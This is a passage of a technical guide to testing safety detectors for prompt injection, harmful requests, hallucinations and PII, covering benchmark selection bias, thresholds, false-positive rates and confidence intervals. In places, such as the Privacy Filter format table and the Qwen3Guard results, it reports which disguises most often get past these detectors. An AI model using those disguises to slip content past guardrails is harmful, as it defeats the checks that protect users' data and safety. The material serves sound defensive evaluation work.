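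Existing public collections are an easy source of cases written by outsiders. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* uses them instead of generated prompts to avoid building in its authors' ideas of how attackers write. However, a detector may have been trained on them. Akhi found that deepset's detector, which was trained on the other part of deepset's public collection, caught 98.3% of the 60 injections in that collection's test set, while ProtectAI's two detectors caught 41.7% and 36.7%.

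Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested a different kind of detector, one that flags requests for harmful content. Young ran ten open models with between 1 and 9 billion parameters on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 new ones. Many of the new prompts presented a harmful request as business or research work. Qwen3Guard-8B, from Alibaba, had the highest accuracy on the public prompts, 91.0%, but its accuracy fell to 33.8% on the new ones. Young suggests that the public prompts may have been in its training data.

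These figures are accuracies, so they can depend on the proportion of prompts that were harmless. Only 10 of the 145 new prompts were harmless, compared with about 500 of the 1,300 public ones. Accuracy can therefore differ between the two groups even if recall is the same.

We can estimate recall from Young's totals. Qwen3Guard classified 49 of the new prompts correctly. At most 10 of those were harmless, so it caught between 39 and 49 of the 135 new harmful prompts. It caught about 767 harmful prompts overall, which leaves between 718 and 728 of the 800 public ones. The table shows the same calculation for two other models.

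| Model | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Estimated recall, public | Estimated recall, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |

Qwen3Guard did far worse on the new harmful prompts. LlamaGuard's accuracy also halved, but its recall hardly changed, because it missed most harmful prompts whether or not they were new. Young's conclusion that every model got substantially worse on new attacks therefore doesn't hold for recall.

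Even Qwen3Guard's drop may not be due to memorising the public prompts, because the new prompts also used different kinds of disguise. Young acknowledges a possible bias towards styles expected to succeed. New prompts written in the old styles would help to separate the two explanations. Reviewers agreed closely on the labels for the new prompts, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.89 (0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

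Language models can write thousands of cases cheaply, but they tend to repeat themselves. In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 write texts for a translation test, translate them and judge the translations. Averaged over four language pairs, each model ranked its own translations first on the test it had written and judged. The bias was smaller but still present when separate software judged the translations. Although the researchers asked for varied texts, each model's texts were more similar to one another than to the other models' texts, even across topics.

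The effect was strongest in languages for which the models had little training data, such as Bemba and Aymara, so it may be weaker in English. Xu and colleagues did not test detectors either. Still, a tester who uses a language model to write cases should avoid testing an LLM judge built on the same model, or at least add cases from other authors and compare the results.

### One model plants errors and another removes the easy ones

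Simply asking a model for false statements often produces errors that are easy to spot. *DetailVerifyBench* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used a second model to remove these easy errors. Its task was to find the false words in long image captions, which is similar to checking an answer against a source.

The researchers began with captions, averaging more than 200 words, that Gemini-3-Pro had written for 1,000 images. Annotators corrected only the errors, so comparing the two versions showed which words had been wrong. The researchers sent back any batch that scored below 97% in a final check. This gave them a set of real errors and a set of clean captions.

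They then planted errors in the clean captions:

1. Gemini-3-Flash changes details such as a number, a colour or the position of an object, and marks the words it has changed.
2. GPT-5.2 reads the altered caption without the image or the marks, and tries to find the errors from the text alone.
3. The system removes the errors that GPT-5.2 found and tells Gemini-3-Flash which they were and how GPT-5.2 recognised them.
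4. Gemini-3-Flash uses this feedback to plant new errors, and the loop repeats.

The loop keeps only errors that can't be found without the image. If a caption describes three cups in one sentence and four in another, GPT-5.2 can find the contradiction from the text alone, so the loop discards that error. A tester of hallucination checks could run the same loop with the shop's returns policy in place of the image, but would need to check a sample by hand, because the loop would also keep a planted change that happens to be true.

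During the test itself, the models could see the images. GPT-5.2's recall on the planted words was 0.75 before any filtering, 0.64 after one round and 0.53 after two. A third round made almost no difference, so the researchers stopped at two. Because GPT-5.2 had also done the filtering, the remaining errors might have been hard only for GPT-5.2. But they were also harder for Qwen3-VL-8B, a small model that had no part in the filtering. Its recall fell by a similar amount, from 0.71 to 0.47.

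The real errors were even harder to find. Gemini-3-Pro found 66% of the planted words but only 10% of the real ones. GPT-5.4's recall fell similarly, from 61% to 9%, so the drop was probably not just because Gemini-3-Pro had written the original captions and was blind to its own mistakes. The ranking of all the models tested was similar on both sets, with a rank correlation of 0.947 for recall, where 1 would mean identical order. The planted errors were therefore useful for comparing models, but recall on them greatly overstated how many real errors a model would find.

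### When a detector's misses become the benchmark

Keeping only the cases that one detector missed can reverse a comparison with another. Suppose a tester has 1,000 evasive cases and detector A catches 800 of them. The tester publishes the other 200 as a benchmark and then runs detector B on it.

| | The 800 cases A caught | The 200 cases A missed | All 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector A catches | 800 | 0 | 800 (80%) |
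| Detector B catches | 600 | 150 | 750 (75%) |

A scores 0% on the benchmark and B scores 75%, although A catches more of the full pool. A scores 0% because the tester chose only cases that A missed. B's score matches its recall on the full pool only because its misses are independent of A's. If B had the same weaknesses as A, it might catch 700 of the cases A catches and 50 of the cases A misses. Its recall on the full pool would still be 75%, but it would score 25% on the benchmark.

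The effect is smaller when several models choose the cases. Suppose a panel drops every question that at least half of its members answer correctly. One member's vote then matters only when the others' answers don't already settle the result. In those cases the question stays only if that member fails it, so its vote can lower its own score on the remaining questions but never raise it. Li (2026), in *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?*, proves this and estimates the penalty on a set of programming tasks at 4.07 percentage points with 8 models on the panel and 0.39 with 96.

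In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) filtered four language test sets using 18 older models in turn. A model usually fell several places in the ranking, and never rose, when the set had been filtered with its own base version. The filtering also favoured cases on which human annotators disagreed.

Wrong labels become more common in a filtered set for a similar reason. Suppose 20 of the 1,000 cases are harmless, and A correctly lets them through. The tester counts them among A's 200 misses, so wrong labels make up 2% of the pool but 10% of the benchmark. A detector that wrongly flags those 20 cases gets credit for catching them.

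The simplest remedy is to keep the full pool and report recall on both it and the hard cases. If the tester publishes only the hard cases, Li recommends naming the models that chose them, stating the selection rule and reporting those models' scores separately. The same applies to sets chosen by disagreement, such as FaithBench, a hallucination benchmark of summaries on which existing detectors disagreed, and to benchmarks built with knowledge of the detector they test.

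## Calculating recall, its uncertainty and its cost in false alarms

The tester can run the detector on a labelled pool of cases and count how many it catches. The count depends on the detector's threshold, so the tester should set that first, using harmless text and none of the test cases.

### Setting the threshold on separate harmless data

Suppose the shop wants its PII detector to flag about 1% of harmless replies. The tester collects 2,000 real replies that reviewers have found free of PII and splits them at random into two halves. The detector scores the first half, and the tester picks a threshold that 10 of those 1,000 scores exceed. With the threshold fixed, the tester runs the detector on the second half to measure the false-positive rate, and on the evasive cases to measure recall. The tester can't measure the false-positive rate on the first half, because the threshold was chosen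 to flag exactly 1% of it. If the detector flags 14 replies in the second half, the tester should report recall at a false-positive rate of 1.4%.

A threshold that suits one kind of harmless text may not suit another. Biswas (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, set thresholds for three released injection detectors, one from ProtectAI and two from Meta's Prompt Guard 2 family. Each threshold was the 99th percentile of the detector's scores on 399 harmless prompts. Biswas then applied the same thresholds to other harmless text, with these false-positive rates:

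| Harmless text | ProtectAI v2 | Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | Prompt Guard 2 (22M) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts used to set the threshold | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Prompts from a jailbreak collection | 1.3% | 16.6% | 19.6% |
| Emails and tables | 39.7% | 14.5% | 2.7% |
| Prompts with words typical of injections | 46.0% | 19.2% | 13.0% |

ProtectAI's detector stayed close to the target on the jailbreak collection but was the worst of the three on emails and tables. A tester therefore needs harmless text from the setting where the detector will be used.

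The test data can also influence the detector in less visible ways. *Where the Numbers Come From* (2026) audits the code behind published detectors of computer intrusions. MAGIC used its results on the test data to set its threshold. Orthrus scored every saved version of its model on the test data and reported the result of the best one. On one dataset, that version scored 0.37, while the final version scored 0.10.

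### Stating the false-positive rate

Biswas also tested an LLM judge, Qwen2.5-7B, with a threshold set in the same way. Some of the test injections told a model to change the form of its answer, for example by translating it. The judge caught 19.5% of these and ProtectAI's detector caught 30.7%. But ProtectAI's detector also flagged 39.7% of the harmless emails and tables, while the judge flagged 0.1%, so comparing the two on recall alone would be misleading. Flagging 40% of all documents at random would have caught more of these injections than ProtectAI's detector did, with about the same number of false alarms.

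The same detector can look adequate or useless depending on its threshold. In Liu's tests on AgentDojo, a set of simulated agent tasks, PIGuard caught 73.1% of injections at its default threshold but also flagged 20% of the harmless outputs. With false alarms held to 1% of harmless outputs, it caught only 2.1% of injections. Overall accuracy can hide such a drop. *Reasoning's Razor* (2025) found that letting models reason before answering improved their overall accuracy at detecting unsafe text and hallucinations. But at a 1% false-alarm rate, reasoning cut one safety classifier's recall from 40.0% to 13.8%.

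Recall figures from different datasets are hard to compare, even at the same false-positive rate. Meta reported that its first Prompt Guard caught 71% of attacks at a 1% false-positive rate. *PromptShield* (2025) measured 12.8% at the same rate on its own dataset.

The choice of harmless cases can matter as much as the choice of bad ones. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) trained a DeBERTa-v3 detector that caught 98.4% of injections while flagging 1% of ordinary harmless prompts. At the default threshold, it also flagged 31.4% of 872 harmless prompts on security-related topics, taken from public collections. Raising the threshold would not have fixed this, because many harmless prompts scored above 0.9. In five training runs, they found no threshold that kept both F1 at 0.95 or more and false alarms on these prompts to 10%. A tester should therefore report separate false-positive rates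 for ordinary text and for hard negatives such as these.

The false-positive rate also needs a unit, such as per window or per document. Some detectors divide a long document into overlapping windows and flag the document if any window exceeds the threshold. If each window has a false-positive rate *p* and the errors are independent, the rate for a document with *N* windows is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) gives an example of a 2,000-word document with 402 windows, where a rate of 1% per window becomes 98% per document. The real figure would be lower because neighbouring windows share text, but it could still be far above 1%. Testers can avoid this problem by setting the threshold on whole documents.

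For an agent, it may be more natural to count false alarms by task. At its default threshold, PIGuard flagged 29.5% of the harmless tool outputs in one of Liu's tests. Because most tasks involve several outputs, these false alarms would have stopped 59.8% of the tasks.

### How far chance can move the result

A detector that catches 19 of 20 evasive cases has a measured recall of 95%, but another 20 cases of the same kind might give a different figure. A 95% confidence interval gives a range of true recall values that fit the result. If the tester repeated the test many times with new cases, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true recall.

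Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance*, compares several ways to calculate the interval. A good one for small tests is the Wilson interval, where *p* is the measured recall, *n* the number of bad cases and *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence:

( *p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* √( *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*² ) ) / ( 1 + *z*²/*n* )

For 19 out of 20, this gives (1.046 ± 0.135) / 1.192, or about 76% to 99%. The simpler textbook formula, *p* ± *z* √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), gives 85% to 105%, even though recall can't exceed 100%. In Anglin's simulations with a true recall of 95% and 20 bad cases, the textbook interval contained the true value only 66% of the time. If the detector catches every case, the textbook interval shrinks to the single point 100%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) recommends Wilson or Bayesian intervals for small tests.

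If a detector's true miss rate is *q*, its chance of catching all *n* independent cases in a test is (1 − *q*)^*n*. With 60 cases, this chance is 5% when *q* is 4.9%, so a tester who sees no misses can say with 95% confidence only that the miss rate is below about 5%. For any test with no misses, this upper limit is roughly 3/*n*.

The same calculation shows how many cases a tester needs. To show a recall of at least *r* with 95% confidence and no misses, the tester needs *r*^*n* to be 0.05 or less:

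*n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln *r*

For a recall of 99%, this is 298.1, so the tester needs 299 cases. Allowing one miss raises the number considerably.

| Recall to show | Cases needed with no misses | Cases needed with one miss |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 46 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 |

The tester has to choose the column before running the test. Otherwise, they could run 299 cases, see one miss and add 174 more to try to pass under the other column. With two chances to pass, a detector with a true recall just under 99% would pass about 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

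Many testers only want a reasonably precise estimate. Anglin calculates that estimating a recall near 90% takes about 145 bad cases to get within 5 percentage points either way, and about 562 to get within 2.5 points. Harmless cases do not count towards these numbers, and a tester who wants this precision for each type of evasion needs that many bad cases of each type.

These formulas understate the uncertainty in recall at a fixed false-positive rate, because the threshold is also an estimate. In Liu's AgentDojo test, a judge built on Llama-3.1-8B caught 55.3% of 432 injected outputs at a 1% false-positive rate, with an interval of 26.6% to 75.2%. A judge built on Qwen2.5-7B caught 57.4% of the same outputs, with an interval of only 52.5% to 62.7%. There were 585 harmless outputs, so about six of them determined each threshold. The Llama judge gave a few harmless outputs high scores, so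 its threshold varied widely with how many of them each resample included. More harmless outputs, rather than more injected ones, would have helped reduce this variation.

Liu also chose each threshold on the same harmless outputs that served for the measurement, and acknowledges that this favours the detectors.

### Several versions of one seed

The formulas above assume that the cases are independent, but versions of the same seed usually aren't. If a detector misses one disguised version of a sentence, it is more likely to miss another. The within-seed correlation, *ρ*, measures this tendency. It is 0 when two versions of one seed are no more alike in outcome than any other two cases, and 1 when the detector catches either all of a seed's versions or none. With a recall of 90% and a correlation of 0.5, a miss on one version raises the chance of a miss on another from 10% to 55%.

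To allow for this, the tester divides the number of cases by the design effect, where *m* is the number of versions per seed:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*

For 40 seeds with 5 versions each and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3. The 200 cases therefore give about as much information as 67 independent ones. If the detector catches 190 of them, the Wilson interval is 91% to 97% with *n* = 200 but 87% to 98% with *n* = 67. Anglin recommends reducing the effective sample size further to allow for the small number of groups, which here lowers it from 67 to about 63.

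Adding new seeds therefore provides more assurance than adding new versions of existing ones. With a design effect of 3, showing a recall of 99% takes roughly 900 cases without a miss, or 180 seeds with 5 versions each. Testing 299 unrelated seeds with one version each, also without a miss, would provide the same assurance. Anglin gives an example with 400 texts, a true recall of 90% and a correlation of only 0.1. The interval extends 4.3 points either way with 10 texts per person, and 9.3 points with 50.

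The tester can estimate the correlation from the results, or avoid the formula by using a cluster bootstrap. A program draws 40 seeds at random from the original 40, allowing repeats, and keeps all the versions of each seed it draws. It calculates recall on that sample, repeats this a few thousand times and reports the range of the middle 95% of the results. If the detector catches every case, every sample gives 100% recall, so Anglin adds an imaginary seed with one hit and one miss before sampling.

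Correcting for related cases can widen a confidence interval considerably. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026), a study of models playing games, compared Wilson intervals with intervals from a cluster bootstrap, which kept related trials together. The bootstrap intervals were wider by a median factor of 4.1. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) found that accounting for groups of related questions could more than triple the standard error on popular tests of language models, and recommends reporting the number of groups next to the number of questions.

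Cases can also be related because they share attack wording. Liu's 432 injected AgentDojo outputs came from three attack templates, but Liu resampled the outputs individually. The intervals therefore show how much recall might vary across other outputs containing the same three templates. They would probably be wider if they accounted for new templates.

### When bad outputs are rare

Most of a detector's alarms can be false even when its false-positive rate is low. If the shop's bot sends 100,000 replies, of which 100 leak PII, a detector with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate would correctly flag 90 replies and wrongly flag 999.

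| | Leaks | Harmless replies | All replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 999 | 1,089 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 98,901 | 98,911 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

Precision is 90 / 1,089, or about 8%. A reviewer would have to read about 12 flagged replies to find one leak. In general, if *b* is the share of all outputs that are bad (the base rate), *R* is recall and *F* is the false-positive rate:

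precision = *bR* / ( *bR* + (1 − *b*)*F* )

Better recall would hardly help the reviewer, because precision would rise only to 9% even if the detector caught all 100 leaks. For half the flags to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.09%. To show a rate that low with 95% confidence, the tester would need to run about 3,300 harmless replies without a false alarm.

A small harmless sample also makes the precision estimate very uncertain. If the 1% false-alarm rate came from 10 false alarms in 1,000 replies, its Wilson interval is 0.5% to 1.8%. Across that interval, precision falls from about 14% to 5%, even if recall is exactly 90%.

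Shire and Kim made the same calculation for their DeBERTa-v3 detector, which had an F1 above 0.98 on ordinary test prompts. Its precision would be 89.3% with one injection in every 10 prompts, 43.1% with one in 100, and 7.0% with one in 1,000.

The base rate in live traffic is often unknown. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), which tests whether models can predict unethical actions by an agent, assumes a rate of 8%. That is the share of user requests that are malicious, which the study used as the closest available substitute. At that base rate, the shop's detector would have a precision of about 89% instead of 8%. A tester who doesn't know the rate can report precision for several plausible rates, as Shire and Kim do.

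### An evaluation that audited itself

Mistakes in thresholds, test cases and code can change a result much more than sampling error does. *Fast Models, Slow Evidence* (Jiawei Li, 2026) documents several such mistakes in its own first version. Li tested Laya and Jev, two models that make quick decisions for agents, such as whether a text contains an injection or PII. Li then recalculated every figure from the raw outputs and ran new experiments wherever the design seemed likely to be flawed.

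The first version recommended thresholds that would keep the miss rate at 5% and concluded that Jev could screen requests before an LLM reviewer saw them without adding any misses. Li had chosen and tested these thresholds on the same cases. For the audit, Li repeatedly split the cases at random, chose a threshold on one half and measured the miss rate on the other. The median miss rate was still near 5%, but about half the splits exceeded the target. The 95th percentile of the miss rate was 10% to 17% in tests with 100 to 200 positive cases, and 6% to 8% with 800. Screening with Jev added at least one miss in 47% of splits. Li concludes that promising a miss rate of 5% requires either several hundred positive cases for setting the threshold or a safety margin.

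Another conclusion failed because the harmless cases were unnatural. Li had found that harmless text caused two or three times as many false injection alarms when it arrived as tool output as when it came from a user, and had recommended separate thresholds for the two sources. But the harmless texts were short user queries, which look odd as the contents of an email. Li repeated the test with 120 passages of the kind tools return, such as forum posts and encyclopedia paragraphs. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a 2026 language model, served as a reference.

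| Model | Short queries: from user | Short queries: from tool | Natural passages: from user | Natural passages: from tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laya | 8.3% | 25.8% | 6.7% | 10.0% |
| Jev | 4.2% | 12.5% | 0% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 3.3% | 25.0% | 0% | 0% |

These are false-positive rates. On the natural passages, Jev and DeepSeek raised no false alarms, and Laya's increase was small enough to be due to chance. With only 120 passages, a measured rate of 0% is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 2.5%. On the new cases, Laya caught 71% to 83% of the attacks that stood alone but only 48% to 51% of those embedded in a passage, a weakness that the old cases had not shown.

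Li also suspected that a detector might reasonably mistake the placeholders in the harmless PII cases for PII. In these cases, bracketed labels such as "last name" replaced the personal data. Li changed the labels to natural phrases such as "the person", but Jev's false-positive rate only fell from 66% to 63%, and Laya's AUROC went from 0.41 to 0.40, still worse than guessing. The original conclusion that neither model was fit to screen for PII therefore still held. DeepSeek's false-positive rate fell from 25% to 12%, so the placeholders had made that model look worse than it was.

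The calculations contained two errors. Li had reported that the LLM reviewer agreed with the datasets' safety labels on 91.1% of requests, but because of a bug in the analysis code, that figure measured agreement with a different set of labels. The correct figure was 75.0%. Li had also left the cost of running Jev out of the savings from the screening step. Including it reduced the saving from 23.9% to 4.3%, and at a lower threshold the screening cost more than it saved. Li could correct these figures without running the models again because every raw response had been kept.

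## Testing PII detectors

One reply from a support bot can contain a name, an address and two phone numbers, and a PII detector may find only some of them, or only part of one. Before calculating recall, the tester has to decide whether to count texts, identifiers or characters, and how much of an identifier the detector has to find for it to count as found.

### What counts as a catch

Suppose a reply ends with "call her on 555-0123", and reviewers have marked the eight characters of the phone number as PII. The table shows how four scoring rules would treat three possible results.

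| Detector masks | Exact span | At least 80% overlap | Any overlap | Share of the number hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 555-0123 | Caught | Caught | Caught | 100% |
| on 555-0123 | Missed | Missed | Caught | 100% |
| 555 | Missed | Missed | Caught | 38% |

A span is an unbroken stretch of text. The 80% rule comes from *TIDE 2.0* (2026), which describes a tool for removing identifying details from clinical notes. The rule divides the number of characters that both the reviewers and the detector marked by the number that either marked. If the reviewers mark "555-0123" and the detector marks "on 555-0123", the overlap is 8 characters out of 11, or 73%. This is below 80%, so the rule counts a miss even though the detector hid the whole number.

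The second result hides the number and one harmless word, while the third leaves the last four digits visible. Exact scoring counts both as misses, and any-overlap scoring counts both as catches. Any-overlap scoring may be good enough for a detector that only sends suspicious replies to a reviewer, since either result would raise the alert. It is too lenient for redaction, because it gives full credit for numbers that people can still partly read. Exact scoring is too harsh, and researchers sometimes relax it. *Bootstrapping Text Anonymization Models with Distant Supervision* (2022) accepts a mask over "from Winnipeg" where the label covers only "Winnipeg".

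Many studies score PII detectors by counting tokens (word fragments). This gives partial credit for a partly detected identifier, but a twelve-token address counts as much as twelve one-token names. *RedactionBench* (Brynjólfsson, Jayakrishnan and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by measuring how much of each identifier the detector covers and weighting all identifiers equally. Masking harmless text lowers the score. On its 200 documents, OpenAI's Privacy Filter scored 0.58 out of 1, and the best frontier models, using tools, scored 0.71.

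A single unmasked mention of a name reveals it, even if the detector masks every other mention. *The Text Anonymization Benchmark (TAB)* (2022) therefore counts an entity as masked only if the detector completely hides every mention of it. Walia, Nudell and Chohlas-Wood (2026), in *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit*, used a stricter rule that failed a whole document if one name remained visible. They ran several tools on 1,067 real police narratives. At least one name remained in 66.6% of the narratives after Privacy Filter, in 71.3% after Microsoft's open-source tool Presidio, and in 22.8% after GABRIEL, an OpenAI tool that they ran with GPT-5.4.

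Privacy Filter's result is compatible with its token recall of 0.98 on a standard benchmark. A detector that independently catches each name with 98% probability will leave at least one name in 67% of documents that contain 55 names, because 1 − 0.98^55 = 0.67. Privacy Filter's recall may also have been lower on police reports than on the benchmark. Walia and colleagues' own tool left a name in only 2.1% of narratives, though they had improved it by studying its errors on the same sample.

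The most lenient rule counts a detector as successful if it finds anything in the text. Singh and Narayanan (2025), in *Unmasking the Reality of PII Masking Models*, tested three older detectors on about 17,000 generated texts, each with a planted item of PII. Presidio found nothing in only 4% of the adversarial texts that named the type of PII. But it may have found something other than the planted item, and when it did find the planted item, it gave the wrong type 92% of the time. A wrong type may not matter for redaction, so we can't tell from either figure how many planted items Presidio would have hidden.

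### Partly hidden numbers

Whether a partly hidden number counts as caught depends on what someone could do with the digits still visible. *PerceptFence* (Negi and Beshane, 2026) counts a value as exposed if an unbroken run of at least 70% of its characters survives, which is 12 digits for a 16-digit card number. If only 11 digits remain, the rule counts the card as hidden, even though the other five have only 100,000 possible combinations and the Luhn check rules out nine in ten of those.

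They also rescored their test with limits of 50% and 90%. Their tool's overall recall only moved from 39.2% to 40.1%, probably because it usually hid a value completely or not at all. Testers can run the same check on any detector. If recall changes a lot with the limit, the detector is leaving many identifiers partly visible, and the report should give recall at each limit.

Some tools rewrite the text instead of masking parts of it, so there are no masked spans to compare with the labels. For these tools, *Subject-level Inference for Realistic Text Anonymization Evaluation* (2026) checks whether the original string still occurs in the output. A phone number that the tool had only reformatted would count as removed. Removing spaces and punctuation from both the string and the output before the search would catch the simplest cases.

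### Privacy Filter on disguised data

The August 2026 model card for Privacy Filter, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, reports results on both ordinary and disguised PII. On PII-Masking-300k, a large synthetic benchmark of ordinary PII in six languages, the filter's token recall was 0.980 and its precision was 0.940. For the disguised test, OpenAI had frontier GPT models write sentences with PII in nine unusual formats.

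| Format | Cases | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual spacing | 270 | 0.631 | 0.699 |
| Look-alike characters or emoji | 247 | 0.907 | 0.824 |
| Line breaks within the item | 219 | 0.812 | 0.453 |
| Digits as words | 156 | 0.674 | 0.715 |
| Phonetic alphabet | 115 | 0.694 | 0.273 |
| Worded separators, such as "dot" | 85 | 0.976 | 0.561 |
| Emoji in place of a word | 46 | 0.962 | 0.949 |
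| Emoji in place of a symbol | 31 | 0.935 | 0.906 |
| Very short names | 24 | 0.958 | 0.885 |

Extra spaces lowered recall the most, although a person can still read the text easily. Replacing the separators in emails and web addresses with words had almost no effect on recall.

The model card doesn't say whether these recall figures count tokens or spans. Its results by language on the standard benchmark seem to count spans, because their average F1 is 0.926, the same as the overall span score. The corresponding recall is about 0.96. If the format results also count spans, 0.96 is the fairer baseline, but recall still fell by more than 30 points with unusual spacing. Some of that drop may come from the new sentences rather than the spacing, and the card has no results for the same sentences with normally written PII to rule this out.

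The low precision comes mostly from how the filter handled the PII itself. Words from the phonetic alphabet, such as "Charlie" and "Oscar", look like names. When line breaks split a web address, the filter labelled two of the pieces as people's names. This lowers precision, even though masking those pieces would hide part of the address. The card gives no results for matched hard negatives, so the rate of false alarms on harmless text in these formats is unknown.

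OpenAI also wrote 178 cases in which the surrounding text describes the PII as something else. Recall on these was 0.687 and precision was 0.728. In one example, the text introduces a personal email address and then calls it the title of a painting, so the right label is clear. In another, an account number appears as a sequence of dice rolls. The sentence doesn't show that it is an account number, although it contains digits that an ordinary die can't produce. A careful reviewer might label it harmless, so some of the misses may be reasonable.

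### When the clue is missing

Privacy Filter relies heavily on words that identify what a number is, such as "my home landline number". OpenAI tested this with three sets of about 1,200 short English examples. These words came just before the PII in the first set and just after it in the second, and the third set had none.

| Type of PII | Recall, clue before | Recall, clue after | Recall, no clue |
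|---|---|---|---|
| Phone number | 0.919 | 0.574 | 0.318 |
| Date | 0.894 | 0.496 | 0.220 |
| Account number | 1.000 | 0.916 | 0.797 |
| Email address | 1.000 | 0.974 | 0.962 |
| All eight types | 0.863 | 0.705 | 0.584 |

An email address is recognisable without context, but a bare phone number could belong to a business, and the filter is supposed to let business numbers through. OpenAI labelled these bare numbers as PII because it had generated them as PII. The test included no bare business numbers, so it couldn't measure how many of them a stricter detector would wrongly flag.

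A bare number can be a leak. If a customer asks for someone's phone number, the bot may reply with only the digits, so that only the question shows what they are. The tester should give the detector exactly the text it will receive in use, whether that is the reply alone or the whole conversation. A detector may miss PII even when it receives the whole conversation. In another test, OpenAI explained a code word early in a long chat and put the PII it referred to much later, and recall fell as the distance between them grew.

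The card reports two overall recall figures, 0.863 and 0.956, for what appear to be the same 1,181 English examples with the clue before the PII. It doesn't explain the difference, which may arise because one table counts tokens and the other counts spans.

### How the mix of cases sets the average

A tester who wants one figure for the nine formats has to decide how much each should count. If *w* is a format's share of the cases and *r* is the recall on that format, overall recall is the sum over all formats *c*:

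*R* = Σ *w*_*c* *r*_*c*

*TIDE 2.0* uses this formula for types of PII. Applied to Privacy Filter's nine formats, it gives three quite different results:

| Weighting | Recall |
|---|---|
| By number of cases (1,193 in total) | 78% |
| Equal weight for each format | 84% |
| Worst format only | 63% |

The equal-weight average is higher because the filter did well on the three smallest sets, where the results are least certain. With 24 cases, a recall of 0.958 has a 95% interval of about 0.80 to 0.99.

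Nothing about the detector has to change for the average to change. If OpenAI had included 70 cases of unusual spacing instead of 270, the average weighted by cases would have been 82% instead of 78%. When a detector's recall differs between two tests, the tester can separate the two causes:

change in recall = Σ *w*_*c* (*r*′_*c* − *r*_*c*) + Σ (*w*′_*c* − *w*_*c*) *r*′_*c*

The marked symbols are the values in the second test. The first sum is the part due to changes in recall on each format, and the second is the part due to the different mix of formats. In the spacing example, the first sum is zero, so the second accounts for the whole increase.

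Someone who knows which format the filter misses most often can use it every time, and the filter would then catch about 63% of their attempts. The filter might catch even fewer attempts that combine two formats than attempts that use either one alone, but the model card doesn't report results for combinations.

### Checking the labels

Many of Privacy Filter's apparent errors on PII-Masking-300k were errors in the benchmark's labels. OpenAI had GPT-5.4 review the spans that the filter had flagged but the benchmark had not labelled, and GPT-5.4 classified about 10,000 of them as PII. Human reviewers checked 100 of these classifications and agreed with all of them, though up to about 3% of the full set could still be wrong.

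OpenAI also tried the same review on labelled spans that the filter had not flagged. Human reviewers agreed with GPT-5.4 on only 85% of these, so OpenAI did not use the model's judgements to change the labels. Leaving the 10,000 spans out of the count raised token precision from 0.940 to 0.968 and recall from 0.980 to 0.981.

This review could not find PII that both the benchmark and the filter had missed. If the benchmark lacks labels for 10,000 items that the filter found, it probably also lacks labels for some that the filter didn't find, and those don't count as misses, so the filter's true recall may be below 0.98. GPT-5.4 may also miss some of the same kinds of PII as the filter, because a model from the GPT-5 family had labelled part of the filter's training data. A tester can look for this missed PII by having people read a random sample of the texts in full.

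People also disagree about what counts as PII. Brynjólfsson and colleagues asked 85 participants to redact documents from their benchmark. The participants agreed with 89.4% of the redactions that the researchers considered mandatory, but with only 47.7% of those that depended on context. The benchmark treats context-dependent redactions as optional, so masking them cleanly doesn't affect a detector's score. It makes sense to build evasive cases from mandatory PII, so that a miss is clearly a detector error.

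A detector can also score low because its definition of PII differs from the test's. On SPY, a set of synthetic legal and medical questions, Privacy Filter's token precision was only 0.414, partly because SPY labels only information about the person asking. After OpenAI trained the filter on a tenth of SPY's training data, its precision rose to 0.963 and its recall from 0.795 to 0.960.

### Accidental mess

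In *Mind the Gap*, Zafar and Nowaczyk (2026) tested PII detectors on text that imitates careless typing. They wrote 56 templates with missing punctuation, abbreviations, misspellings, slang or a mixture of languages, and filled each with ten sets of invented data to make 560 examples containing 2,330 items of PII. They compared these examples with 100 tidy ones. The detectors were spaCy, a language-processing library that recognises names and places; Presidio, which combines patterns with name recognition; and Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model from 2024.

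| Type of PII | Qwen2.5-3B, tidy → messy | Presidio, tidy → messy | spaCy, tidy → messy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | 0.938 → 0.471 | 0.725 → 0.457 | 0.725 → 0.457 |
| Card number | 1.000 → 0.543 | 0.900 → 0.700 | not tested |
| Person's name | 0.733 → 0.777 | 0.967 → 0.951 | 0.967 → 0.951 |
| Email address | 1.000 → 0.938 | 1.000 → 0.952 | not tested |
| Social security number | 1.000 → 0.922 | 1.000 → 1.000 | not tested |

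Location recall fell to about 0.46 for all three detectors. Presidio and spaCy had identical figures because Presidio uses spaCy to recognise names and places. Their results are therefore not independent, and running both would not have caught any more locations. The towns were also hard to recognise because software had invented their names (for example, "Salaston").

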